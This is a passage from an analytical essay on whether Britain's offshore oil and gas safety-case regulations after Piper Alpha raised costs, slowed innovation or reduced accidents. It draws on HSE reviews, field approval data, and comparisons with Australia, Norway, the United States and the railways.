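HSE refused none of the safety cases, but Baily wrote that it had accepted many only after companies committed to major programmes of improvement. There hadn't been time to finish all the work before the deadline. Existing installations could keep operating while HSE assessed their cases.

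The absence of refusals offered only limited reassurance to a company planning a new design. Refusing an existing installation's case would have meant shutting down a working platform or rig, so HSE had a strong reason to negotiate. It would have had less reason to negotiate over a platform that had not yet started production. At least one case also failed without being refused. The owner of a drilling rig did not show that the risks to its workers were tolerable and would not commit to upgrading the rig. The owner withdrew the safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain.

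Assessors put their objections in written "issue notes". By the end of March 1995 they had sent 13 at the highest level, for issues the company had to resolve before HSE could accept the case, and 575 at the second level, for issues that might prevent acceptance. Companies had resolved all but one of the first group and all but 42 of the second.

Most of these exchanges improved the document rather than the installation. HSE looked at the notes for a limited number of cases and found that about 10% had led to tangible safety improvements, such as engineering changes. Another 45% led the company to clarify its argument, and the remaining 45% to supply more information. The improvements could be substantial. One company replaced six mooring lines on a floating production platform, and another improved the heat protection on the escape routes to its lifeboats. HSE put the cost of each major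 change at between £10,000 and £8 million.

HSE argued that the indirect effect of assessment might be at least as great, because companies that expected a thorough review would fix problems before submitting their cases. Companies spent £780 million on equipment and building work, far more than a few dozen changes of that size would cost, which is consistent with HSE's argument. But they had other reasons to spend the money, and HSE acknowledged that it could not easily measure the indirect effect.

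The records contain less about new installations. HSE had received only 13 safety cases for designs by March 1995, and some came too late for its comments to influence the project much. The details of a platform emerge as the design develops, so a company that waits until it can write a detailed case will almost inevitably submit it late. HSE intended to discuss this with the industry, particularly as companies were starting to use faster project schedules. HSE didn't report whether any of the 13 projects had lost time.

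### The fuller evaluation

HSE had promised that in 1996 it would provide updated costs and benefits and a more complete study of risk. But in November 1998 a minister told Parliament that an evaluation of the regime's effectiveness was still under way (Hansard, 1998). The following year AUPEC, an Aberdeen firm, produced *Evaluation of the offshore safety legislative regime* (1999) for HSE.

This is presumably the Aberdeen University review that HSE mentioned in its *Post Implementation Review* (2020) of the 2005 regulations. HSE wrote that the university had reviewed the requirements in 1999 and that the Health and Safety Commission had judged them fundamentally sound in 2004. It cited no updated figures from the 1999 work. Long after the 1999 review, the Aberdeen university economists Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp wrote in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made* that very little analytical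 work had examined the regime's effect on safety.

### Why three-yearly resubmission ended

The managers' complaint about paperwork eventually led to a change in the law. HSE had to assess each installation's safety case every three years, even if little had changed. It came to see this as a burden on companies and a poor use of its own staff, because inspectors who were reading documents could not be offshore checking whether companies followed them. HSE also worried about "paper safety", in which a company writes a safety case to satisfy the regulator and then makes little use of it.

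The 2005 regulations, which took effect in April 2006, therefore ended the repeated submissions. In HSE's example, a typical platform makes ten fewer submissions over its life. Six of these are the three-yearly updates, three are cases for combined operations, such as a drilling rig working alongside a platform, and one is the design case, which the early notification replaced. HSE assumed the number of combined operations. The work would fall by less than the number of submissions, because companies still had to carry out the five-yearly reviews.

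HSE concluded in 2020 that the revision had met its aims, but it relied largely on a comparison of the old and new rules and on an expert's desk study. It did not report how many submissions companies had avoided or how many extra inspections its staff had made. In its survey of companies, 20 of the 21 people who answered the question agreed that a safety case was the most effective way to control major hazards. The one who disagreed said that few people read it. HSE reached these respondents through trade associations, so it again did not hear from companies that had left British waters or never entered them.

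The Commission had a different concern about companies with few resources. *Proposed replacement of Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*, by the law firm CMS, reported that the Commission feared some operators could not afford to carry out their duties properly. One possible remedy was to return legal responsibility to the companies that held the oil licences. That might protect workers from an operator without enough money or staff, but it would not make a safety case cheaper for a small company to produce.

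The revision could save companies only a small part of their early spending, because the documents had made up about 14% of it. But much of the rest was the one-time cost of fixing old platforms. The documents may well have been a larger share of the cost of a later platform, so cutting them may have mattered more than the 1995 figures suggest.

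## New technology and new companies offshore after 1992

British North Sea oil production rose by 36% between 1991 and 1995, while companies were writing their safety cases and waiting for HSE to accept them. This is weak evidence that the regime did no harm, because a field takes years to build. More than half of the oilfields that started up between 1992 and mid-1996 had government approval before 1992. Approvals are a better guide, since they show when companies committed to new projects. *Tax or Technology?* (Martin, 1997), a study for the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies, gives figures for both production and approvals.

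| Year | Oilfields approved | Oilfields producing | Output (million barrels a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 5 | 31 | 2.63 |
| 1986 | 2 | 33 | 2.62 |
| 1987 | 3 | 36 | 2.56 |
| 1988 | 7 | 38 | 2.39 |
| 1989 | 7 | 44 | 1.90 |
| 1990 | 8 | 49 | 1.88 |
| 1991 | 9 | 48 | 1.83 |
| 1992 | 4 | 55 | 1.91 |
| 1993 | 3 | 66 | 1.97 |
| 1994 | 6 | 72 | 2.43 |
| 1995 | 1 | 72 | 2.49 |

Approvals averaged about three a year from 1984 to 1987, almost eight from 1988 to 1991, and 3.5 from 1992 to 1995. Critics of safety cases would predict the later fall, but it returned approvals to roughly their earlier rate, and the unusual period was the one just after Piper Alpha. The highest count came in 1991, when companies had read Cullen's report and knew that safety cases were coming. Some may have hurried to get approval first, though they would have gained little, because existing installations needed an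 accepted case too.

Part of the fall is probably an artefact of the counting. Martin's count of approvals starts in 1973 and totals 85, the same as the number of fields in the study, which covered only fields producing by mid-1996. A field approved in 1994 or 1995 and still under construction would therefore be missing. This explains the low counts in 1992 and 1993 less convincingly, because companies had more time to finish building those fields. The figures also stop three years after the regulations took effect, too early to show whether approvals recovered.

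The same cut-off makes it hard to judge whether projects were taking longer. Fife, discovered in April 1991, was producing by mid-1996, whereas Arbroath, discovered in 1969, did not start until after 1985. But the study would have left out any slow project among the recent discoveries, because it would not yet have been producing. The type of field clearly mattered. Hamish, a tiny field discovered in January 1988, needed a single well connected to a nearby vessel and was in place in 1990. Nelson, a very large field discovered two months later, started up in 1994.

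### Subsea wells and floating vessels

Subsea tie-backs spread quickly over these years. In a tie-back, the company puts the top of the well on the seabed and runs a pipeline to an existing platform instead of building a new one. About 40% of the fields that started up after 1985 used subsea wells. The average cost of a subsea installation fell from £20 million per well in 1990 to £6.5 million in 1995, according to figures Martin cites.

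Floating production vessels perform most of the functions of a fixed platform. They can start producing oil sooner, and a company can move them to another field when the first is depleted. BP's *Seillean* produced from the Cyrus field between April 1990 and March 1992 and then moved to Donan. Other small fields that used floating production included Angus, Blenheim, Gryphon and Hudson.

The safety-case regime did not stop either technology, and it may have favoured them. Subsea equipment has no crew and eliminates the vertical pipe between seabed and platform, which can corrode or be hit by a ship. A company that uses subsea equipment can argue that its design removes some hazards, which is the kind of measure HSE prefers.

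Companies volunteered six safety cases for trials before the law took effect. One was for the AH001, a floating vessel that Amerada Hess used to produce from three small fields, including Hamish. The company began writing the case in early 1991 and submitted it in January 1992. Its engineer John Spittal told Oil & Gas Journal that several features of the design helped the safety argument, such as wells far from the crew and a layout that wasn't "high rise". The team studied 36 ways oil or gas could escape and the danger of a crane dropping something onto the flexible pipes. It then added fire protection to the vessel's separators and rerouted some of the loads.

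The trial gave HSE experience with a fairly new kind of installation before it had to make binding decisions about one. This should have reduced the disadvantage of being the first company to use one. However, the AH001 was already operating when Amerada Hess began the work, so this example can't show whether a company would have risked building such a vessel without knowing if HSE would accept it.

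### Cheaper projects and the CRINE programme

Lower costs made many of these projects possible. Adelman (1997), in *What do recent N. Sea unit cost changes mean?*, used four published lists of forthcoming North Sea projects to estimate the investment needed per barrel of oil and per unit of gas. Oil in the 1992 list cost $5.46 a barrel to develop. Companies could have developed the first list's oil and gas for 31% less at the unit costs of the latest list, which covered 1996 to 2003.

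An industry can lower its average cost just by dropping its worst projects, which would be a sign of decline. Adelman rejected this explanation for the North Sea because its producers increased capacity by about 50% between 1990 and 1995. But the four lists of projects included Norwegian ones, and one list was entirely Norwegian. The estimates therefore can't show whether costs fell more slowly in British waters than they would have without safety cases.

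In 1993, the year the safety-case regulations took effect, companies and the government set up a programme to cut the British industry's costs, usually known as CRINE (Cost Reduction in the New Era). Each operator tended to specify its own steelwork, pipework, coatings and electrical equipment, so a supplier could rarely sell the same design twice. CRINE's working groups tried to simplify these specifications. Standard designs would take less time to draw and manufacture, and suppliers could keep some items in stock. Another aim was for operators to accept a common check on suppliers' quality instead of each repeating it.

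Operators were also changing their contracts. For the Andrew field, BP and its contractors agreed on a target cost of £373 million. The contractors would receive 54% of any saving and pay the same share of the first £50 million of any overrun. BP had originally expected to spend $675 million, but the project cost $435 million, which was also less than the $506 million Adelman's estimates implied for a field of its size.

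How much CRINE contributed to the general fall in costs is uncertain. Recharge, a trade publication, credits it with cutting costs by 40% and speeding up approval of suppliers' new technology. Oil & Gas Journal's *Production at what cost?* (2000) was less enthusiastic, referring to "claimed success". By then another programme, LOGIC, had replaced CRINE.

Under CRINE, the offshore industry deliberately standardised its equipment to save money. So if British platforms came to resemble one another after 1993, that would not by itself show that safety cases had slowed innovation. Companies might have chosen familiar designs to save money, or because they feared having to make an unfamiliar safety case. Besides counting designs, a researcher would have to find out the companies' reasons for choosing them.

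Faster projects also made design safety cases more likely to reach HSE too late to have much influence, as some already had. If a company shortens its schedule and orders equipment sooner, even a case submitted promptly may arrive after changes have become expensive.

HSE made some effort to fit its work to companies' needs. It agreed with the industry on 61 existing safety cases to assess first, including at least one from each operator, so that companies could use its comments when preparing or revising others. It also let companies reconsider improvements they had promised. When CRINE and market conditions led them to do so, HSE's inspectors assessed the technical arguments for the alternatives, according to Baily. Under prescriptive rules, a company with a cheaper solution would more often have needed an exemption.

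The Miller platform gives a rough idea of how much the new approach to safety added to the cost of a large project. BP's project director estimated in 1991 that safety measures adopted since Piper Alpha would cost an extra £50 million, about 4% of the £1.3 billion development. The equipment on the platform grew from 27,000 to 29,000 tonnes, mainly because of blast protection and greater separation between parts of the plant. Its designers were responding to the disaster before the regulations existed, so not all of the 4% can be attributed to safety cases. A cost increase of that size would be hard to detect in an industry whose costs were falling by almost a third.

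### Oil prices, taxes and field size

The oil price had been weak since 1991, which should have discouraged new projects. But in its March 1993 budget the government abolished petroleum revenue tax, a special tax on oil profits, for newly approved fields and cut it from 75% to 50% for older ones. The safety-case regulations took effect about ten weeks later. A simple comparison of the years before and after 1993 therefore can't separate the effects of the regulations from those of the large tax cut, which could have hidden some harm from the regulations. The budget also ended a tax relief for exploration, and ending it may have reduced later discoveries.

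Martin tried to separate the effects of tax cuts from those of new technology by modelling each field's income and costs. The model treated a field as worth developing if it returned at least 15% a year on the investment. Martin then removed either the tax cuts of 1983 and 1993 or the new technology from the model, and checked which fields fell below 15%. Fields that had started up since 1985 produced 977,000 barrels a day more in 1995 than in 1991. The table shows what made these fields worth developing.

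| Reason the field was worth developing | Increase, 1991–1995 (thousand barrels a day) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tax cuts only | 355 | 36% |
| New technology only | 109 | 11% |
| Either one, or both together | 13 | 1% |
| Neither was needed | 397 | 41% |
| Returned less than 15% anyway | 103 | 11% |

Two large fields, Scott and Nelson, account for most of the oil that needed neither tax cuts nor new technology. Without them, production would have recovered much less, regardless of the safety rules. New technology made 17 fields worth developing, compared with only seven for tax cuts, but most of the 17 were small. Martin also estimated that technology had added more than 2.7 billion barrels to the reserves of older fields, a gain the table does not include.

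Field size also explains why the number of producing fields is a poor measure of innovation. Of the 54 fields that had started up since 1985, 46 held less than 200 million barrels. Companies had usually developed the biggest discoveries first, so they later needed many more fields to produce the same amount of oil. Some of the burst of approvals after 1987 may also have come from old discoveries that had only recently become profitable. Once companies had developed the best of these, approvals would have fallen under any safety regime.

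The cost of a safety case could still have mattered for the smallest fields. The industry's trade association estimated that writing one cost about £1 million, or $1.5 million at the time. Spread over 200 million barrels, that is less than one cent a barrel. Hamish held only 3 million barrels, so a separate platform with its own safety case would have added about 50 cents a barrel, or 9% of the average development cost in Adelman's first list. Connecting Hamish to the AH001 avoided this cost, because the vessel needed a safety case anyway. The regime gave companies another reason to choose tie-backs for small fields, although these were already much cheaper than a new platform.

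Beyond the effects of price, tax, technology and field size, little in these figures clearly needs safety cases to explain it. The figures rule out a collapse in new technology, but not a modest effect from safety cases. Martin's model has no scenario without safety cases and includes only fields that companies developed, so it leaves out any project that a company dropped because of the regime. Companies did accept some thin margins. Fields that returned less than 15% produced about a third of the oil from new fields between 1986 and 1995, though the companies may have expected better returns when they made their decisions.

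### Could a newcomer buy a safety case?

None of this shows whether small companies could enter the market, because established operators could have owned all the new fields. A test would need to track the number of operators and the largest companies' share of production from the 1980s into the 2000s. It would also have to account for changes in licensing and for large companies selling old fields as production declined, since both could bring in small companies even if safety cases kept others out.

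The Nelson field shows that a smaller company could at least complete a major project during the change of regime. Enterprise Oil bought the interests of BP, Chevron and Conoco in the area in December 1987, after years of disappointing drilling there. It discovered the field within months and had it in production by 1994. By 1996 only one British field produced more. But Enterprise discovered Nelson before the Piper Alpha disaster, so its example is weak evidence on whether the new duty would have deterred a company that had not yet invested.

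New companies could buy much of the expertise they lacked. Even Amoco, which operated 21 North Sea installations, included safety consultants and an engineering contractor on the team that wrote its safety cases. According to HSE, risk assessment was often the only part that a company bought from outside. A small company could also avoid having to finance a platform by hiring a floating production vessel from a contractor, at a daily rate or for a payment linked to production.

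Some companies got help with their safety cases from a larger neighbouring operator. Conoco maintained platforms for Phillips and Ranger in the southern North Sea and provided day-to-day operating services. Phillips and Ranger had to submit their own safety cases, but Oil & Gas Journal reported that these relied considerably on Conoco's safety management system. This kind of arrangement makes entry easier but leaves the newcomer dependent on a competitor.

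Hiring consultants saves a small company from keeping a full team of specialists, but the fixed cost of a safety case is still a greater burden for it than for a large company. Large companies didn't obviously pay less per safety case, though. Shell had 29 to write, more than any other operator, and spent £1 million to £1.5 million on each. Its platforms may have been unusually complex, which would hide any saving from repetition. Consultants also take their knowledge with them when they leave. Baily warned that their involvement usually ended once HSE had accepted the case, while the company still had to operate by it.

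### What Australian companies complained about

Australia began replacing its detailed offshore rules with safety cases in 1992. Its record can't show what would have happened without the safety case requirement, but companies could tell a public review which rules delayed them most. The Productivity Commission's 2009 report, *Regulatory burden on the upstream petroleum (Oil and gas) sector*, found that more than 150 statutes governed the industry. It estimated that slow approvals could be reducing the value of the country's oil and gas by billions of dollars a year. It attributed the slow approvals to duplication between national and state governments, and singled out environmental and heritage procedures for unnecessary delay.

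The Commission recommended keeping the safety regulator separate from other regulators and extending its work to pipelines, subsea equipment and wells. It did not propose removing safety cases, and its support for extending the regulator's work suggests that it did not think safety assessment was a main cause of delay.

Companies took much the same view. In its *Submission to the Productivity Commission Review of the Regulatory Burden* (2008), APPEA, whose members produced about 98% of Australia's oil and gas, complained at length about other approvals but described the safety-case regime as "working extremely well". Safety decisions had set time limits. The government was supposed to offer a production licence within two months of receiving a full development plan, but according to APPEA it had never done so. The wait was usually nine to twelve months, counted from the preliminary plan.

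This praise carries some weight because APPEA was writing to a body that was looking for burdens to remove. But it is weaker evidence about whether the regime deterred new companies, because established producers could be content with rules that kept out competitors. APPEA argued that small companies suffered most from regulation and that some were taking their exploration budgets overseas, but it attributed this to the number of overlapping approvals, and especially to rules on access and the environment.

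APPEA's main objection to the safety regulator was "prescription by stealth". It said that new guidelines on crew accommodation and helicopters added requirements when they should have explained existing ones. Bills and Agostini (2009) noted in *Offshore Petroleum Safety Regulation* that the Commission had also warned against "regulatory creep". Their inquiry, which followed a gas pipeline explosion in Western Australia, supported safety cases but found the regulator seriously short of staff and too reluctant to give advice. It recommended that the regulator plan its support for each operator before accepting a safety case, taking account of the operator's experience. That could particularly help newcomers, who have no earlier safety case to work from.

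The overlap between regulators has lasted much longer. NOPSEMA's *Summary of opportunities* (2025) suggests a single national regulator for offshore industries, drawing on the Commission's 2009 proposal.

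## Whether accidents fell

If safety cases delayed some platforms, the delay was a net loss only if the gain in safety was too small to justify it. Even a small gain could justify a large cost, because accidents can be so expensive. *The Cost-Benefit Hurdle for Safety Case Regulation* (Hopkins, 2013) put the cost of the Deepwater Horizon blowout, which killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, at $40 billion. The safety-case regulations had cost the British industry £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. Cutting the chance of one such blowout by ten percentage points would have saved an average of $4 billion, which is more than the regulations had cost, even after adjusting for inflation.

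The American government also suspended other companies' drilling after the blowout. By one estimate, the suspension cost billions of dollars and eliminated tens of thousands of jobs. It is much harder to establish whether the British regime made such an accident less likely.

### Deaths and injuries offshore

Fewer workers died after the regulations took effect in May 1993. The table uses the official figures in Hansard for oil and gas extraction in Great Britain and excludes the 167 deaths on Piper Alpha.

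| Period | Deaths a year | Major injuries a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–87 to 1992–93 | 7.1 | 82 |
| 1993–94 to 1995–96 | 2.3 | 48 |
| 1996–97 to 1997–98 (new reporting rules) | 2.5 | 35 |

Worker deaths fell to one in 1993–94 and one in 1994–95, although by March 1995 HSE had accepted fewer than half of the safety cases for existing installations. Companies may have become safer while preparing their cases, or because of changes they had already made after Piper Alpha. The earlier average also includes a 1992 helicopter crash near the Cormorant Alpha platform that killed 11 people, and a platform's safety case would probably have done little to prevent the crash.

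The improvement lasted. HSE's *Offshore Statistics & Regulatory Activity Report 2021* (2022) counts four deaths from 2012 to 2021, or about 1.4 a year per 100,000 full-time workers. Before the regime, the rate was about 19 a year per 100,000 workers, excluding Piper Alpha and the Cormorant Alpha crash. This is a rougher estimate, based on the offshore workforce of 29,300 that Hansard (1989) gives for June 1988. In the year of Piper Alpha, about one offshore worker in 170 died.

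HSE's recent count leaves out helicopter flights. Four passengers died when a helicopter crashed off Shetland in 2013, matching HSE's ten-year total. Deaths at work also fell over these decades in British industries that never had safety cases, so some of the offshore improvement would probably have happened without them.

Injury figures are less reliable than death figures because they depend on what companies report. Woolfson wrote in *Safety on North Sea oil platforms is being hampered by free market philosophy* that the rate of deaths and serious injuries had not improved significantly since Piper Alpha, and accused the industry of "massaging" its statistics. The official figures show an improvement, but they were unreliable. The government first published 29 major injuries for 1996–97, and later information suggested that the true number was 49.

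Even accurate injury figures are a poor guide to the risk of disasters. Most injuries come from falls, lifting and moving objects, and a company can manage those well while neglecting the danger of an explosion. The European Commission overlooked this when it proposed safety cases across the European Union after Deepwater Horizon. It estimated that the British regime had halved the rate of major accidents. According to Hopkins, the Commission had no such trend to rely on, and assumed that the risk of a disaster had fallen by the same 50% as injuries and deaths. Hopkins, who supports safety cases, called the estimate "largely a guess".

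### Escapes of oil and gas

Hydrocarbon releases, which are uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas, are a better warning sign. The Piper Alpha disaster began with one. They are also common enough to count. There were 4,294 in British waters between 1992 and 2012, and HSE classed 192 of them as major. But the records begin in 1992, so nobody can compare the rates before and after the regulations.

Releases have fallen since then, from a peak of more than 300 in 1994 to just over 100 in 2011, according to the trade publication Energy Voice. The most serious releases fell fastest. HSE recorded 47 major or significant releases in 2012 and 16 in 2021, although part of the fall reflects lower production. The rate for all releases combined was the same in both years, at 67 per million barrels of daily output. Neither comparison is exact, because HSE changed how it classified spills of diesel and helicopter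 fuel.

Acheampong and colleagues tried to separate the trend from other influences by modelling the number of releases per installation from 1995 to 2011, taking account of each installation's type, age, location and water depth. Releases fell by 3.2% a year, or about 40% over the period. They presented this as consistent with the safety-case regime, but Energy Voice reported that the regime had caused the fall.

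The study can't show that the safety case regime caused the fall, because all its data come from years when the regime was in force and it has no comparison with another country. Better valves and gas detectors could equally explain a steady fall. The trend was also no longer statistically significant once the model included the oil price, which affects how much companies spend on maintenance.

The timing also gives reason to doubt that safety cases caused the fall in releases. In the study's year-by-year estimates, releases per installation hardly changed between 1995 and 2004, then fell to about 40% below the 1995 level by 2008. (The estimate for 2011 is almost five times the 1995 level, which contradicts the raw counts and is probably an error, so the yearly figures need some caution.) If the duty to write a safety case caused the fall, the effect took more than ten years to appear. The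 fall fits better with a campaign by HSE's inspectors, who concentrated on releases between 2000 and 2004 and on maintenance after that. The two explanations overlap, since inspectors check an installation against its safety case.

In the same study, installations between 10 and 20 years old had about 40% more releases than those less than five years old. If a safety-case regime delayed the replacement of old platforms, it could therefore increase the number of releases. But the oldest installations had a release rate close to that of the newest.

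Recent figures suggest that progress has slowed. HSE warned the industry in 2018 that its safety performance was stagnating (*Process safety leadership findings of Energy Division inspection programme*, HSE, 2025). Provisional figures in HSE's *Quarterly HCR Stats 2024 Q4* (2025) show that significant hydrocarbon releases rose from 21 in 2023 to 24 in 2024, with no major releases in either year. At a meeting with HSE (2025), a representative of the offshore union RMT complained that companies were not clearing their maintenance backlogs.

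### How many quiet years would be enough?

British waters have not had another disaster like Piper Alpha, as supporters of the regime often point out, but such disasters are so rare that their absence is weak evidence for the regime.

Suppose that an industry has one disaster every ten years on average. If nothing changes, the chance of getting through a given number of years without one is:

chance of no disaster = e^(−years ÷ 10)

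If accidents had continued to occur independently at an average rate of one per decade, the chance of seeing none in 30 years would be e^(−3), or about 5%. A researcher who saw no accidents in that time could therefore be fairly confident that the industry had become safer.

But suppose a new regime halves the rate, to one disaster every 20 years. The chance of 30 years without a disaster is then e^(−1.5), or 22%. In the other 78% of cases at least one disaster happens, and the researcher can't reliably tell whether the rate has fallen. The researcher would have to wait almost 200 years to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. By then the industry would have had about ten disasters, instead of the 19 or so expected at the old rate.

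Britain's own numbers are weaker evidence than those in this example. Its waters had one disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha in the 26 years between the start of gas production in 1967 and the regulations of 1993. If the true rate had stayed at one every 26 years, there would still be a 28% chance of having none in the 33 years since the regulations.

Adding Norway strengthens the evidence a little. Robin Pitblado of DNV, a risk consultancy, made the comparison for Hopkins. Norway lost 123 people when the *Alexander Kielland* rig capsized in 1980, so the two countries had two disasters in about eight years. At that rate they would have had about six more in the next 25 years, but they had none. Pitblado warned that the numbers were too small to rely on.

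A simple calculation supports this warning, because the evidence of an improvement looks weaker when the count starts earlier. If two disasters happened at random times during those 33 years, the chance that both would fall in the first eight is (8/33)², or 6%, which looks like fairly good evidence. But those years are counted from the year of the first disaster. If the count starts in 1971, when Norway's first large oilfield began producing, the chance rises to (18/43)², or about 18%.

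The result also depends on what counts as a disaster. In 1991 a new Norwegian platform, Sleipner A, sank before it began operating. Pitblado left it out because nobody was on board, but with a crew it could have been a disaster like the *Alexander Kielland*.

Onshore chemical plants have the same problem. HSE commissioned a study of the 1999 rules that require these plants to submit safety reports. In 2006 the researchers reported no direct evidence that the rules had reduced the risk of major accidents, and said they would not have expected any because such accidents are so rare.

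### Norway and the United States

The best comparison would track Britain, Norway and the United States from the 1980s onwards. The United States kept its prescriptive rules, so it could show what happened without safety cases. Norway is less useful because it changed its rules at about the same time as Britain, and Hopkins treats the Norwegian system as essentially a safety-case regime.

The available figures cover only 2007 to 2009, so they can be used to compare safety in Norway and the United States but not to measure how much it changed. In data collected by an international group of regulators, Norway had a lower death rate and proportionally fewer fires, collisions and losses of well control, but reported about twice as many injuries. Hopkins gives injuries less weight because they more easily go unreported, and concludes that Norway controlled major hazards better. But Norway might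 already have been safer before 1992, in which case the regime would not explain the difference.

*Lessons from the North Sea* (Steinzor, 2011) uses figures from a drilling industry association to argue that the gap was small. Companies submitted the figures voluntarily, and nobody audited them. They cover Europe as a whole and don't separate out Britain. The table adds up the figures for the three years and converts the totals to rates.

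| Drilling, 2007–2009 | US waters | European waters |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 113 million | 106 million |
| Deaths | 5 | 1 |
| Recorded injuries and deaths per million hours | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Injuries causing lost work time, per million hours | 1.0 | 1.6 |

European waters did better on deaths and on all recorded injuries, but worse on injuries that kept people off work. The difference in deaths, one in European waters against five in the other region, could be due to chance. If both regions had been equally dangerous, a split at least this favourable to Europe would have occurred about one time in eight.

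The comparison also depends heavily on the choice of years. Deepwater Horizon killed 11 people four months after these figures end, more than twice as many as died in American drilling during the three years they cover. But if a disaster means more than 100 deaths, as it did in the North Sea comparison, American waters, which had no safety cases, had no disasters before or after 1992.

### The American debate after Deepwater Horizon

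The presidential commission that investigated Deepwater Horizon recommended that the United States adopt something similar to the North Sea's safety cases. The recommendation led legal scholars and safety experts to debate how well the British regime worked.

Paterson (2011), in *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore*, defended goal-setting regulation mainly by describing what Britain had before. The drilling rig *Sea Gem* sank in 1965, killing 13 people, and an inquiry called for detailed safety rules. The government issued its first substantive offshore health and safety rules in 1976. Rules on controlling wells came last, in 1980, when several of the North Sea's largest fields were already producing. Paterson argued that a regulator who tries to prescribe every detail for a fast-changing industry will always be behind. The late arrival of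 the rules supports the claim that goal-setting suits new technology, but it doesn't show that the rules blocked better designs.

Steinzor, a law professor at the University of Maryland, opposed adopting the British system, partly because of its secrecy. Only the company, its consultants, the regulator and sometimes a workers' representative can see a complete safety case, so outsiders can't check whether it is any good. American pollution permits, by contrast, are public. Paterson's article doesn't answer this objection. Secrecy may also slow innovation, since a new company can't learn from the arguments the regulator has already accepted.

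Steinzor also objected to how much risk Britain tolerates. Britain allows a worker's chance of death to be as high as 1 in 1,000 a year, while the US Supreme Court had suggested in 1980 that a 1 in 1,000 chance of death from a workplace chemical could be significant enough to regulate. If anything, this comparison understates the difference, because the British limit is annual. A worker who faced it for 40 years would have about a 4% chance of being killed.

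However, the British figure is an upper limit, and ALARP usually requires companies to go below it. The recorded death rate from 2012 to 2021 was about one-seventieth of the limit, but that decade had no disaster, so the rate understates the risk.

Steinzor's argument about money is weaker because it leaves out the offshore multiplier of six for gross disproportion. She wrote that British companies need to spend no more than £1 million, then about $1.6 million, to save a life, and contrasted this with the $8.8 million that the US Environmental Protection Agency used. The multiplier raises the British figure to about $9.5 million, slightly more than the American one.

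Steinzor's most practical objection was that the United States had too few inspectors. Britain had about one inspector for every three installations, while the United States had one for every 56, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. looks to British model to improve offshore drilling safety* (2010). Steinzor counted 55 inspectors for about 3,500 installations in the Gulf. Matching the British ratio would have required almost 1,200, and she did not expect Congress to pay for them.

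Supporters of safety cases largely agree with her on this point. *Explaining "Safety Case"* (Hopkins, 2012) lists a competent, independent and well-funded regulator among the five basic features of a working regime. Without one, safety cases are accepted without real scrutiny, as happened with a British military aircraft that crashed in 2006. Hopkins adds that inspectors must be able to talk to a company's risk managers as equals, so the government has to pay inspectors much more than regulators usually earn. If it doesn't, companies may spend money on safety cases that do little to improve safety.

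Both sides also cited the same British evidence. Between 2004 and 2007 HSE's inspectors examined about 100 offshore installations and found serious problems with maintenance. According to Steinzor, the physical condition of the plant was poor on more than half of them. The ventilation systems that should keep smoke and gas out of the workers' refuge failed in some way in 64% of tests. Refuges had been the largest named item in companies' early spending on the regime, so some of the equipment that safety cases had led companies to install was no longer working properly.

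Steinzor took this as evidence that safety cases don't change what companies do offshore. Paterson found the results "deeply troublesome" but thought the fault lay in how companies and HSE applied the regime. Inspectors had found the main structures and the pipes and vessels containing oil and gas in reasonable condition, and the regulator had discovered the problems before they caused a disaster. Paterson also asked what critics would put in the regime's place, and advised the United States to borrow selected British ideas rather than the whole system.

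Steinzor's alternative was for the government to require the best available failsafe equipment, train workers to use it, and impose heavy civil and criminal liability after accidents. She also asked why BP, which had worked under the British regime for years, had failed so badly in the Gulf. A possible answer from Hopkins is that many companies manage hazards properly only when a strong regulator is watching, so BP's experience in Britain would not necessarily have changed its behaviour elsewhere.

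Safety cases and fixed rules are less opposed than the debate suggests. Hopkins pointed out that a safety-case regime can keep some fixed rules, and that a regulator can enforce the technical standards a company chooses in its safety case. A general duty to reduce risk would also close a gap in American law. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, the American workplace regulator proposed an $87 million fine, partly because existing relief valves didn't meet an industry standard. BP replied that the standard was only a recommendation. That argument would have helped BP much less under a duty to do whatever is reasonably practicable.

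In the end the United States adopted only part of the British approach. Offshore companies had to analyse their hazards and set up a safety management system, but they did not need the regulator to accept the analysis before starting work. The regulator's director said the agency would carry out very few audits itself.

Hopkins argued that, apart from the regulator's fees, a full safety-case regime would cost a company little more if it was already following these rules properly. That may be true of the analysis and equipment, but it leaves out the cost of delay and the risk of refusal.

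### Train accidents

Railway accidents are more frequent than offshore disasters, so their trend is easier to measure. Andrew Evans, a transport risk specialist at Imperial College London, measured it in *Rail Safety and Rail Privatisation in Britain* (2007). Many people had blamed privatisation for a series of fatal crashes, including Ladbroke Grove in 1999, which killed 31. Evans fitted a trend to fatal train accidents per kilometre travelled from 1967 until privatisation, extended it into the following years, and compared it with the actual accident rate.

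Railway accidents had been falling for decades before privatisation and continued to fall afterwards. Evans found no evidence that privatisation had made the railway more dangerous, and most measures of safety improved faster than before. Because accidents were already falling, the new arrangements cannot be credited with the whole improvement.

The result is weak evidence about safety cases specifically, because they arrived together with privatisation. If the break-up of the railway did some harm and safety cases did some good, the two effects could have cancelled out. New equipment also reduced the risk, particularly a system that automatically brakes trains that pass red signals, which the railway had largely installed by the end of 2003. Given Evans's work, the new regime as a whole is unlikely to have made trains much more dangerous, but we can't tell from it how many accidents safety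 cases prevented.

### What reviews of safety cases found

Sujan and colleagues found the same gap in the evidence when they compared several industries to decide whether healthcare providers should write safety cases. They thought the method could help providers understand their risks, but advised against using it mainly to prove to a regulator that care was safe enough. Critics in other industries had complained that companies wrote safety cases just to comply, and healthcare had less experience of managing safety systematically. The researchers called for more research on the effectiveness and cost of safety cases.

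*Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a report by the US National Academies, compared ways of regulating industries such as pipelines and offshore oil. It rejected the simple choice between prescriptive and "performance-based" rules, because people use the second label both for rules that set a measurable result and for rules that require a company to plan how it will manage its risks. A regulator can check whether a company has met a measurable result, but a plan to prevent a catastrophe is much harder to judge, since a company with a bad plan may go decades without an accident. The report therefore advised regulators to consider the hazard, the companies and their own staff's abilities instead of assuming that one type of rule is always better.

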